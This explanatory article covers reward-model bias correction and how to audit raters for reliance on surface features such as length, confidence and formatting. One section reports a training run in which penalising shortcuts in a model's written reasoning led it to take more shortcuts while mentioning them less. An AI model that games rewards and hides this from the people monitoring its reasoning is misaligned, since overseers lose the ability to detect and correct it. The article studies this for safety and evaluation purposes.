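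The length penalty in this experiment may have created a bias against long answers instead of removing a bias towards them. The researchers chose λ in advance, without measuring how much the reward model favoured length. In Fein and colleagues' tests, recent reward models, including three from Skywork, hardly favoured longer answers to the same general request.

The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, an answer that is 25 tokens longer than its rival loses 2 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would have to give the longer answer an 88% chance of winning for the two to tie. A milder correction, matched to a real preference for length, might do less harm. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can meet a length target while getting worse in ways that someone who checked only length and MMLU would miss.

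### Linear reliance and its removal

To analyse such cases in general, *Reward Bias Substitution* defines how much a reward model relies on each feature. Suppose φ₁ is an answer's length, φ₂ its confidence, and so on up to φ_K. The linear reliance is the set of weights *g* that makes a weighted sum of the features match the reward as closely as possible over the audit distribution:

$$\text{reward} \approx g_1\varphi_1 + g_2\varphi_2 + \dots + g_K\varphi_K$$

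"As closely as possible" means that the average squared error is as small as it can be. If Φ stands for the whole list of features and E for an average over the audit distribution, the solution is

$$g = \left(E[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1} E[\Phi \times \text{reward}]$$

The standard correction for feature *i*, called a projection, subtracts that feature's term and leaves the rest:

$$\text{corrected reward} = \text{reward} - g_i\varphi_i$$

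Suppose the features are measured in standard deviations from the average and the reward is 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence + 1 × correctness. An answer two standard deviations longer than average gets 2 points for its length, which the correction subtracts. Measuring the weights again on the same audit distribution gives exactly zero for length and the same values as before for confidence and correctness. The correction will therefore always pass an audit that checks only whether the reward still follows length.

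Linear reliance is a regression weight, like the one for length in Chatbot Arena's style control. It differs slightly from the reliance that counterfactual pairs measure because it can include credit for qualities that correlate with length but aren't in the regression. Subtracting the length term can therefore remove credit for those qualities too.

The weights also depend on which answers someone audits. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which the rule "prefer neutral answers to informative ones" matched 58.0% of the relevant human choices in PRISM, but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena data. Someone basing a correction on PRISM would assume that raters reward neutrality, while someone using Arena would assume that they penalise it.

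### Why different outcomes can look the same

The researchers classify corrections by whether the trained policy's true quality rises or falls and whether the policy shifts towards another spurious feature, one that doesn't itself affect true quality. They call a correction a success if quality rises without such a shift, and a contaminated success if quality rises with one. They call it bias substitution if the policy shifts and quality doesn't rise, and overcorrection if quality falls without a shift.

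They prove that all four outcomes can produce exactly the same audit results. A small version of their argument uses the reward from the example above. Suppose true quality is simply correctness, and the features of the starting policy's answers follow bell curves. By the formula for the trained policy, a reward for length also makes everything that goes with length in the policy's own answers more common. Removing that reward reverses the effect. If length had a weight of *a* in the reward, the average of any other feature changes by

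$$-\frac{a}{\beta} \times \text{its correlation with length in the starting policy's answers}$$

where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With *a* and β both equal to 1, the change is just the correlation with its sign reversed. The next table applies the same correction to four starting policies.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
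|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by one standard deviation in every row. In the third row, the policy's longer answers were more hedged and more often correct, so removing the reward for length makes its answers more confident and less accurate, as in the TriviaQA experiment.

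Suppose a developer audits the correction on a fixed set of answers written by other models. The answers, their features, and their original and corrected scores are the same for all four policies, so any accuracy, win rate or correlation calculated from them is also the same. An answer key doesn't help, since it only shows how well the corrected reward model ranks the audit answers. The outcomes differ because of which features occur together in the answers that each policy writes.

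The proof shows that an audit can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also depends on the audit answers coming from somewhere other than the policy. Someone who audited the starting policy's own answers using an answer key would see the correlations in the table and could predict the direction of each change, at least in this simple example. Standard tests of reward models use fixed collections of answers, so the problem applies to them.

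The proofs rest on several further assumptions:

- The policy gives one answer to each prompt, and training reaches the ideal balance between reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
- Rewards and features stay within limits on the starting policy's answers. The bell curves in the proof have to be cut off at some distance to satisfy this.
- No feature duplicates another, and each can vary while the others stay the same. The researchers call this fragile for some features, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.
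- Someone has specified which features are spurious. Preference data can't fully settle this, because a feature such as length may matter in some ways and mislead in others.

Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves each ranking unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. In the earlier example, a feature with a bonus of 0.5 rose from 10% to 23% of answers at β = 0.5. With doubled scores, it would reach 45%. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so they can make training stronger or weaker without changing test accuracy. The researchers also cite a 2024 study in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a standard test of rankings, produced the weakest policy.

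### Testing the answers that the policy writes

The researchers also prove that a test on the policy-induced distribution can distinguish the four outcomes. A developer trains one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then compares their answers to see how far each untargeted feature has moved and whether true quality has risen. In the example, these measurements are the third and fourth columns of the table, which the audit couldn't supply.

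A full training run isn't always necessary to check whether removing one bias has strengthened another. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends best-of-*n* selection or a short run, with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same correction can help one policy and harm another. It also recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, the test can rule out substitution only among the measured features. It also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and too hesitant on the rest.

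True quality is hard to measure because doing so requires an answer key or trustworthy raters for the policy's new answers. Changes in surface features are much easier to measure. A developer without an answer key could still notice that a length correction had made a policy's answers sound more confident, and could then check a sample of them more carefully.

If quality falls without substitution, trying weaker versions of the correction can help explain why. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction should work. But if the feature carried real information about quality, the loss comes from removing that information, and rescaling the correction generally won't repair it.

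The effects on untargeted features can be hard to predict. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore make such endorsements more common. Yet in the TriviaQA experiment, the policies' sycophancy didn't change significantly, so a link between two features doesn't always lead a policy to substitute one for the other.

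### Published corrections under the same test

The researchers tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-*n* selection. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all answers and subtracts it. On requests from AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four recent reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the link between length and reward became stronger.

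Removing the overall correlation between length and reward can create a bias toward shorter answers, because some questions call for longer answers and also tend to get higher rewards. Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 0, and another has answers of 400 and 500 tokens that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either question, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.9 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting the line removes the overall correlation but leaves the longer answer to each question scoring 0.9 points less than the shorter one. Best-of-*n* selection compares only answers to the same question, so it would always pick the shorter one. Subtracting each question's average length and reward before fitting the line would avoid the problem.

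The other correction was the linear one from *One Bias After Another*. That paper shares three authors with *Reward Bias Substitution*, so those three were testing their own method. The linear correction improved results with four of the five reward models. Across the tests, some combinations of correction and reward model did better than the uncorrected version and others did worse. The clearest loss was a 3.6-percentage-point drop in accuracy on school mathematics problems.

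The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, including these two. For five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. Published results showed the drop for three, and the new tests showed it for two. Twelve others tested a policy's answers and reported an improvement, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers. None supplied the evidence needed to rule out substitution or measured confidence in the policy's answers.

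The review suggests that a claim to have removed a bias usually rests on evidence about the targeted feature alone. The twelve corrections with better policies may still be successes, and a developer could reasonably accept a small rise in confidence in return for better answers.

### A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

A penalty can also hide a behaviour instead of reducing it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this reasoning.

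According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

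If those features are a fair count of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. A developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

In a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened during training anyway. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

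## How to audit a rater for reliance on surface features

Developers can check a rater for reliance on surface features before they train anything on its verdicts. A full audit estimates how predictable the verdicts are, how predictable the errors are, and how much the rater relies on surface features. No single test estimates all three, so the order of the steps matters.

| Step | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
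|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect items whose correctness is known | The rater's error rate on these items | Its error rate where nobody has an answer key |
| 2. Predict the verdict, and then correctness, from surface features | Whether verdicts follow the features more closely than correctness does | Whether the features cause the verdicts |
| 3. Test errors separately | Which kind of answer the errors favour | Why they favour it |
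| 4. Judge counterfactual pairs | How much a chosen feature changes verdicts | Reliance on any other feature |
| 5. Search for features nobody named | New candidates for step 4 | That no others remain |
| 6. Repeat on answers selected or trained to please the rater | Whether this search exploits the rater | What a longer search or another policy would exploit |

### Items with a reliable answer key

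For mathematics, code and factual questions, an auditor can pair a verified answer with a wrong one. For summaries or advice, the auditor can plant a mistake in a sound answer. But planting can fail without the auditor noticing. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) examines machine-generated false answers and sorts them into valid errors, word-for-word copies of the correct text, conversational filler, and fragments of at most three words.

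Copies make a rater look worse than it is. If 20% of the pairs contain two identical answers, a perfect rater can only guess on those and will score about 90%. Fragments make the wrong answer the shorter one, so a rater that rightly rejects them will seem to prefer longer answers. To see whether an automatic test could catch the copies, the same researchers took 50 sentences containing numbers, changed the first number in 30 and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged.

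The items also need variety. To test reliance on length, an auditor needs many pairs in which the correct answer is shorter, and to test reliance on hedging, the auditor needs answers that differ in how much they hedge.

### A small audit in numbers

Suppose an LLM judge compares 300 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one.

| | Correct answer is longer | Correct answer is shorter | All |
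|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 165 | 135 | 300 |
| Judge picks the correct answer | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Judge picks the longer answer | 150 | 45 | 195 |

The simplest surface-only predictor, "the longer one wins", predicts 65% of the verdicts and 55% of the correct answers. (With several features, the auditor would fit the predictor on some questions and test it on others.) The gap of 10 percentage points comes entirely from the judge's errors, because the two percentages differ only where the judge is wrong. Of its 60 errors, 45 favour the longer answer and 15 the shorter one:

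$$\text{gap} = \frac{45 - 15}{300} = 10\%$$

Another 300 pairs of the same kind would give a somewhat different gap. Its standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{45 + 15 - 30^2/300}}{300} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 5 to 15 points, or about two standard errors either side, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The judge's error rate is 9% when the correct answer is longer and 33% when it is shorter, a difference of 24 points with an interval of about 15 to 33.

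Length might still not be the cause. To check, the auditor takes the 135 pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and has each wrong answer rewritten in two ways that keep its mistake. One version is shorter than the correct answer. The other is a placebo, with new wording but the original length. Suppose the judge makes 42 errors with the placebo and 27 with the short version, with 20 verdicts changing from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong when the short version replaces the placebo.

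The error rate falls from 33% to 31% with the placebo and to 20% with the short version. Length therefore accounts for about 11 of the 24 points (interval 4 to 18), and rewriting accounts for another 2. The remaining 11 must come from something else, such as subtler mistakes in the long answers. An auditor who stopped at step 3 would have attributed all 24 points to length.

### When the longer answer is nearly always the better one

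Observing a rater's judgments cannot show whether the rater relies on a surface feature if that feature almost always varies with quality. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers evaluated AI-written legal work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs for 30 tasks at three levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate"), following instructions on qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. The lawyers picked the output from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons between levels.

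The higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of these comparisons. It was shorter in about 11, far too few to compare error rates as in the example above.

Yang and colleagues looked at whether the lawyers did better when the difference in length was larger. The lawyers picked the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences, then 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7% in the quarters with larger ones. There was no statistically significant trend, so an auditor might have concluded that length hardly mattered.

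The researchers then ran an experiment. They kept each excellent output and had the same model write a new, longer version of the weaker one, with a target length of

$$\text{target} = 2 \times \text{length of excellent output} - \text{length of weaker output}$$

If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target for the weaker one was 1,400, so it would be 400 words longer instead of 400 words shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 new judgments on pairs they had judged before. The table shows how often they picked the excellent output.

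| Comparison | Judgments | Original lengths | Reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 points, with a 95% interval of 11 to 41 points. The interval is wide partly because only twelve people took part.

To split the original advantage into two parts, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurt it. If *L* is the part associated with length and *Q* is the rest, then

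$$70.3\% = 50\% + Q + L \qquad\qquad 43.7\% = 50\% + Q - L$$

This gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the advantage over chance, with an interval of roughly 43% to 94%.

The experiment shows that the lawyers' preference for excellent outputs depended heavily on those outputs being longer, but it doesn't show that the lawyers were wrong. The researchers point out that the new versions may have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them. Rewriting may also have changed quality in other ways. A placebo, in which the model rewrote the weaker output at its original length, would have helped measure those other changes, but not the effect of added analysis.

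The answer key is also less certain than in a mathematics test, because "excellent" describes only the instructions the model received. An experienced lawyer found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one 69 times out of 100, but length may have influenced GPT-5.4 as well.

### Errors that come from the rewriting

Language models can easily make counterfactual pairs, but they tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how this can make a feature appear to have an effect it doesn't have. They tested whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review so that those beginning with a vowel no longer did and the others now did.

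One misspelt review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing only the original with the first rewrite would therefore wrongly attribute the 2-point difference to the initial vowel.

RATE therefore compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. For an answer that starts out with the feature, the estimate is

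$$\text{effect} = \text{score(feature removed, then restored)} - \text{score(feature removed)}$$

RATE compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter, so the effect of the rewriter's tidying cancels out. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same idea when they compared exaggerated answers with restored ones. On the film reviews, RATE's estimate stayed close to zero however many spelling mistakes the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more.

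The method is unbiased under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The first condition is doubtful for length. A model that shortens an answer may drop an exception or a step of reasoning, and when it lengthens the answer again, it may add something else instead. The auditor still has to check that both versions contain the same claims and the same mistakes.

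Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on the scores of several leading reward models when they used RATE than when they simply compared the scores of long and short answers. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly a product of the simpler comparison. This fits the earlier finding that newer reward models hardly favour longer answers to the same general request.

When the surface feature is pure formatting, a program can change it and verify that nothing else changed. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) used this method to test programs that try to tell human writing from AI writing. They changed only line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and dashes, and checked that every letter and digit stayed the same. In three collections of scientific abstracts, the human texts had kept the short lines of their source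 files, while the AI texts were mostly unbroken blocks.

Giving AI-written abstracts the layout of human-written ones made one public detector reverse 42–58% of its correct decisions, after subtracting the reversals caused by a placebo that applied the usual AI layout. In a fourth collection, where the AI texts had line breaks and the human texts didn't, the effect was in the opposite direction, as expected if layout is the cause.

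The study also shows why step 2 needs step 4. A simple classifier using 27 surface features separated human from AI abstracts almost perfectly in these collections, yet the layout hardly affected RADAR, another detector. Predicting the correct label from surface features alone shows that the test items contain a shortcut, but not whether a rater uses it.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy warn that counting reversals only among texts the detector had classified correctly can exaggerate the effect, because those texts may be the ones whose layout already suited the detector. They prefer to measure the average change in score over all AI-written texts. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.20–0.27 more than with the placebo.

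### Searching for features nobody named

An auditor can only rewrite features that someone has thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds candidate features in the preference data itself. It represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, then learns to describe each difference using an average of 4 of 32 features.

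These features start out unnamed, so a language model looks at pairs in which one feature is strong and writes a description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second model labels 300 other pairs using only that description, and the researchers keep the feature if the labels match the feature's actual values more closely than chance would explain. A regression then estimates how each feature relates to the rater's choice, holding the difference in length constant.

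On Chatbot Arena, answers with Markdown formatting had a win rate 19 points higher, and refusals had a win rate 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, an older public preference dataset, the win rate was 14 points lower for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. In Community Alignment, it was 34 points lower for answers that emphasised sustainability. The raters were mostly centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues think these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

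On average, these features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so they cover much of what is predictable in the choices. In a follow-up test that went beyond correlation, the researchers reversed the choices in up to 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. This raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

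The method identifies a rater's preferences but not which of them are errors. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to capture whether it is correct. The method also finds only features that differ between the answers in the dataset. If every answer is equally confident, the rater's choices can't show whether the rater prefers confidence.

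Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a list of traits instead. For each pair, a language model marks which answer shows a trait more, or that neither does. The "strength" of a trait is Cohen's kappa between these marks and the rater's choices, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. Because the order of the answers is random, chance agreement is 50%, and the formula reduces to

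$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{pairs where the rater picks the answer with more of the trait} - \text{pairs where the rater picks the other}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

On 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), and examples and confident statements (0.10 each). If the answers in every pair differed in verbosity, 0.16 would mean the wordier one won 58% of the time. The language model marked correctness without an answer key, so it may itself have mistaken confident or detailed answers for correct ones.

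In another dataset, MultiPref, verbosity had a strength of 0.30–0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-expert people and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI raters may follow simpler rules. But most of the other leading traits were weaker for experts by a similar proportion, which would also happen if the experts were just less consistent.

The toolkit can also propose its own traits using *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which looks for written principles that let a language model reconstruct a rater's choices. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the preference against refusals that theirs found.

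A search for surface features that predict a rater's verdicts needs a correction for the number of features tested. At the usual 5% threshold, 32 features with no effect would produce 1.6 false findings on average. An auditor should therefore confirm each candidate on pairs not used in the search, then change the feature and ask the rater for new verdicts.

### Testing the audit with planted features

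An audit that finds no reliance on surface features may have missed it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an automated audit and tested it on features they had planted. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, covers 2.8 million texts and 42 kinds of human verdict, including votes on jokes and decisions to accept scientific papers or merge code. They had language models score texts on many criteria and needed to know which criteria measured quality and which measured something incidental.

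Three of the tests are statistical:

- **Scrambled text.** The judge scores each text with its words shuffled. Shuffling destroys argument and timing but keeps length, vocabulary and punctuation. If a criterion called "comic timing" still separates popular jokes from unpopular ones, it can't be measuring timing.
- **Variance explained.** A regression predicts the criterion's scores from length and formatting. The audit flags a criterion if these explain more than half of the variance.
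- **Comparison within groups.** The audit sorts texts into groups with the same value of a suspect feature, such as length or year, and recalculates how well the criterion predicts the verdict in each group. It flags a criterion whose AUC falls by more than 0.08.

A language model then reads each criterion and decides whether it concerns the quality of the work or merely how someone collected it.

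For the main test, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, so the mark alone predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70. They also wrote two criteria that detected the mark, one disguised as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". Length, formatting and the mark explained 89% of the variance in the disguised criterion's scores. Its AUC was 0.70 across all jokes, but fell to 0.50 when marked jokes were compared only with other marked jokes, and unmarked jokes only with other unmarked ones. Two genuine criteria kept their AUCs of about 0.6, and the audit flagged none of the 112 other quality criteria.

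The researchers built knowledge of the mark into the second and third tests, an advantage an auditor wouldn't normally have. The scrambled-text test didn't use that knowledge, and it missed the mark because shuffling moved it away from the end of the joke, where the criterion no longer responded to it (AUC 0.51). A rater that rewards a closing summary or a warm last sentence could pass the scrambled-text test for the same reason.

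The statistical tests also missed 62 of 68 criteria that the researchers had classed as incidental, leaving those to the language model. That classification seems to rest largely on the same kind of language-model judgement, so it can't establish how many of the 62 really were incidental. A search for telltale character sequences in the titles of code changes missed a notice about merges by a bot, which appeared in only 85 of 141,644 titles. A test of specific phrases found it, because the project's records showed 19% of those changes as merged, against 86% of the rest.

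People had found several such problems by hand before the audit existed. In one collection of cartoon captions, the finalists had curly quotation marks because they came from the magazine's own system, while other entries had straight ones or none. A classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.996. After a first clean-up of the punctuation, it still reached 0.730, and the researchers later found punctuation differences that the clean-up had missed.

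An auditor can test an audit method by planting a preference in the rater. If the rater is secretly instructed to favour answers with exactly three headings, the audit should be able to identify that rule. An audit that misses a planted preference of a given size can't rule out a natural one of the same size.

### Answers chosen to please the rater

The checks so far use a fixed set of answers, but a policy may write different ones. Best-of-*n* selection is an easy first test of this. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to each of 200 new questions. The judge's favourite is correct on 124 questions and a randomly chosen answer on 116, because choosing the favourite gains 22 questions and loses 14. The improvement is 4 points, with an interval from about −2 to +10. The favourites are also 80 words longer on average than the random answers. If this difference typically varies by 100 words from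 question to question, its margin of error is only about 14 words.

The auditor can therefore be sure that selection favours long answers, but not that it favours correct ones, and should check more of the long answers the judge favoured by hand. Rerunning the counterfactual test on those answers would show whether the judge still relies on length to the same degree.

A short training run is a stronger test because the policy can learn to write answers it would almost never have produced by chance. Before the run, the auditor can record how often each feature appears in the policy's answers and, as a tentative early sign, whether it appears more often in correct ones. After the run, the auditor measures quality and every feature again.

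### What a published audit should report

Readers can't interpret a single "bias score" without knowing how the auditor obtained it. A useful report would include:

- the rater's exact version and instructions, or, for people, their expertise, time limit and access to an answer key;
- where the items came from, how anyone knows which answers are correct, and how many items failed a check;
- the number of pairs in which the feature and correctness point in opposite directions;
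- results for unchanged repeats and placebo rewrites, and a human check of a sample of rewrites;
- every feature tested, including those with no effect, and which planted features the audit found or missed;
- intervals that allow for several verdicts coming from the same question or person;
- results on answers selected or trained to please the rater.

The cost depends mostly on who the rater is. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Human verdicts are much more expensive. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, so 300 comparisons would take about ten hours. At the rates the researchers used to value lawyers' time, those hours are worth between $1,200 and $9,600. The cost also rises quickly with precision. In the worked example, 135 counterfactual pairs gave a margin of 7 points, and a margin of 2 points would take about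 1,800 pairs.

An auditor can measure reliance on formatting without an answer key, because a change such as moving a line break doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. The auditor can make the change and see whether the rating changes. To estimate the rater's error rate, the auditor could carefully check 100 answers, which would give a figure to within about 10 percentage points. Testing the rater on easier questions with known answers takes less work, but it could make the rater look better than it is, because a rater may rely more on length when it can't check the substance.

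Some surface features are partly legitimate reasons to prefer a text, and no statistical test can settle how legitimate they are. Spangher and colleagues treat this as a decision that auditors should state openly, since length may be part of what people value in a text or an accident of sampling. The right decision may also vary by task. In the Arena data, voters favoured concise answers for professional emails and wordier ones for song lyrics.

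An auditor can narrow the disagreement by separating useful passages from padding. In a study like JudgmentBench, lawyers who hadn't seen the comparisons could mark which passages of the longer documents a client would need. The auditor could then cut only the unmarked passages and ask for new verdicts. If raters still preferred the same documents, it would be hard to call their preference a bias towards padding. The original preference would be hard to defend if it disappeared after the cuts.
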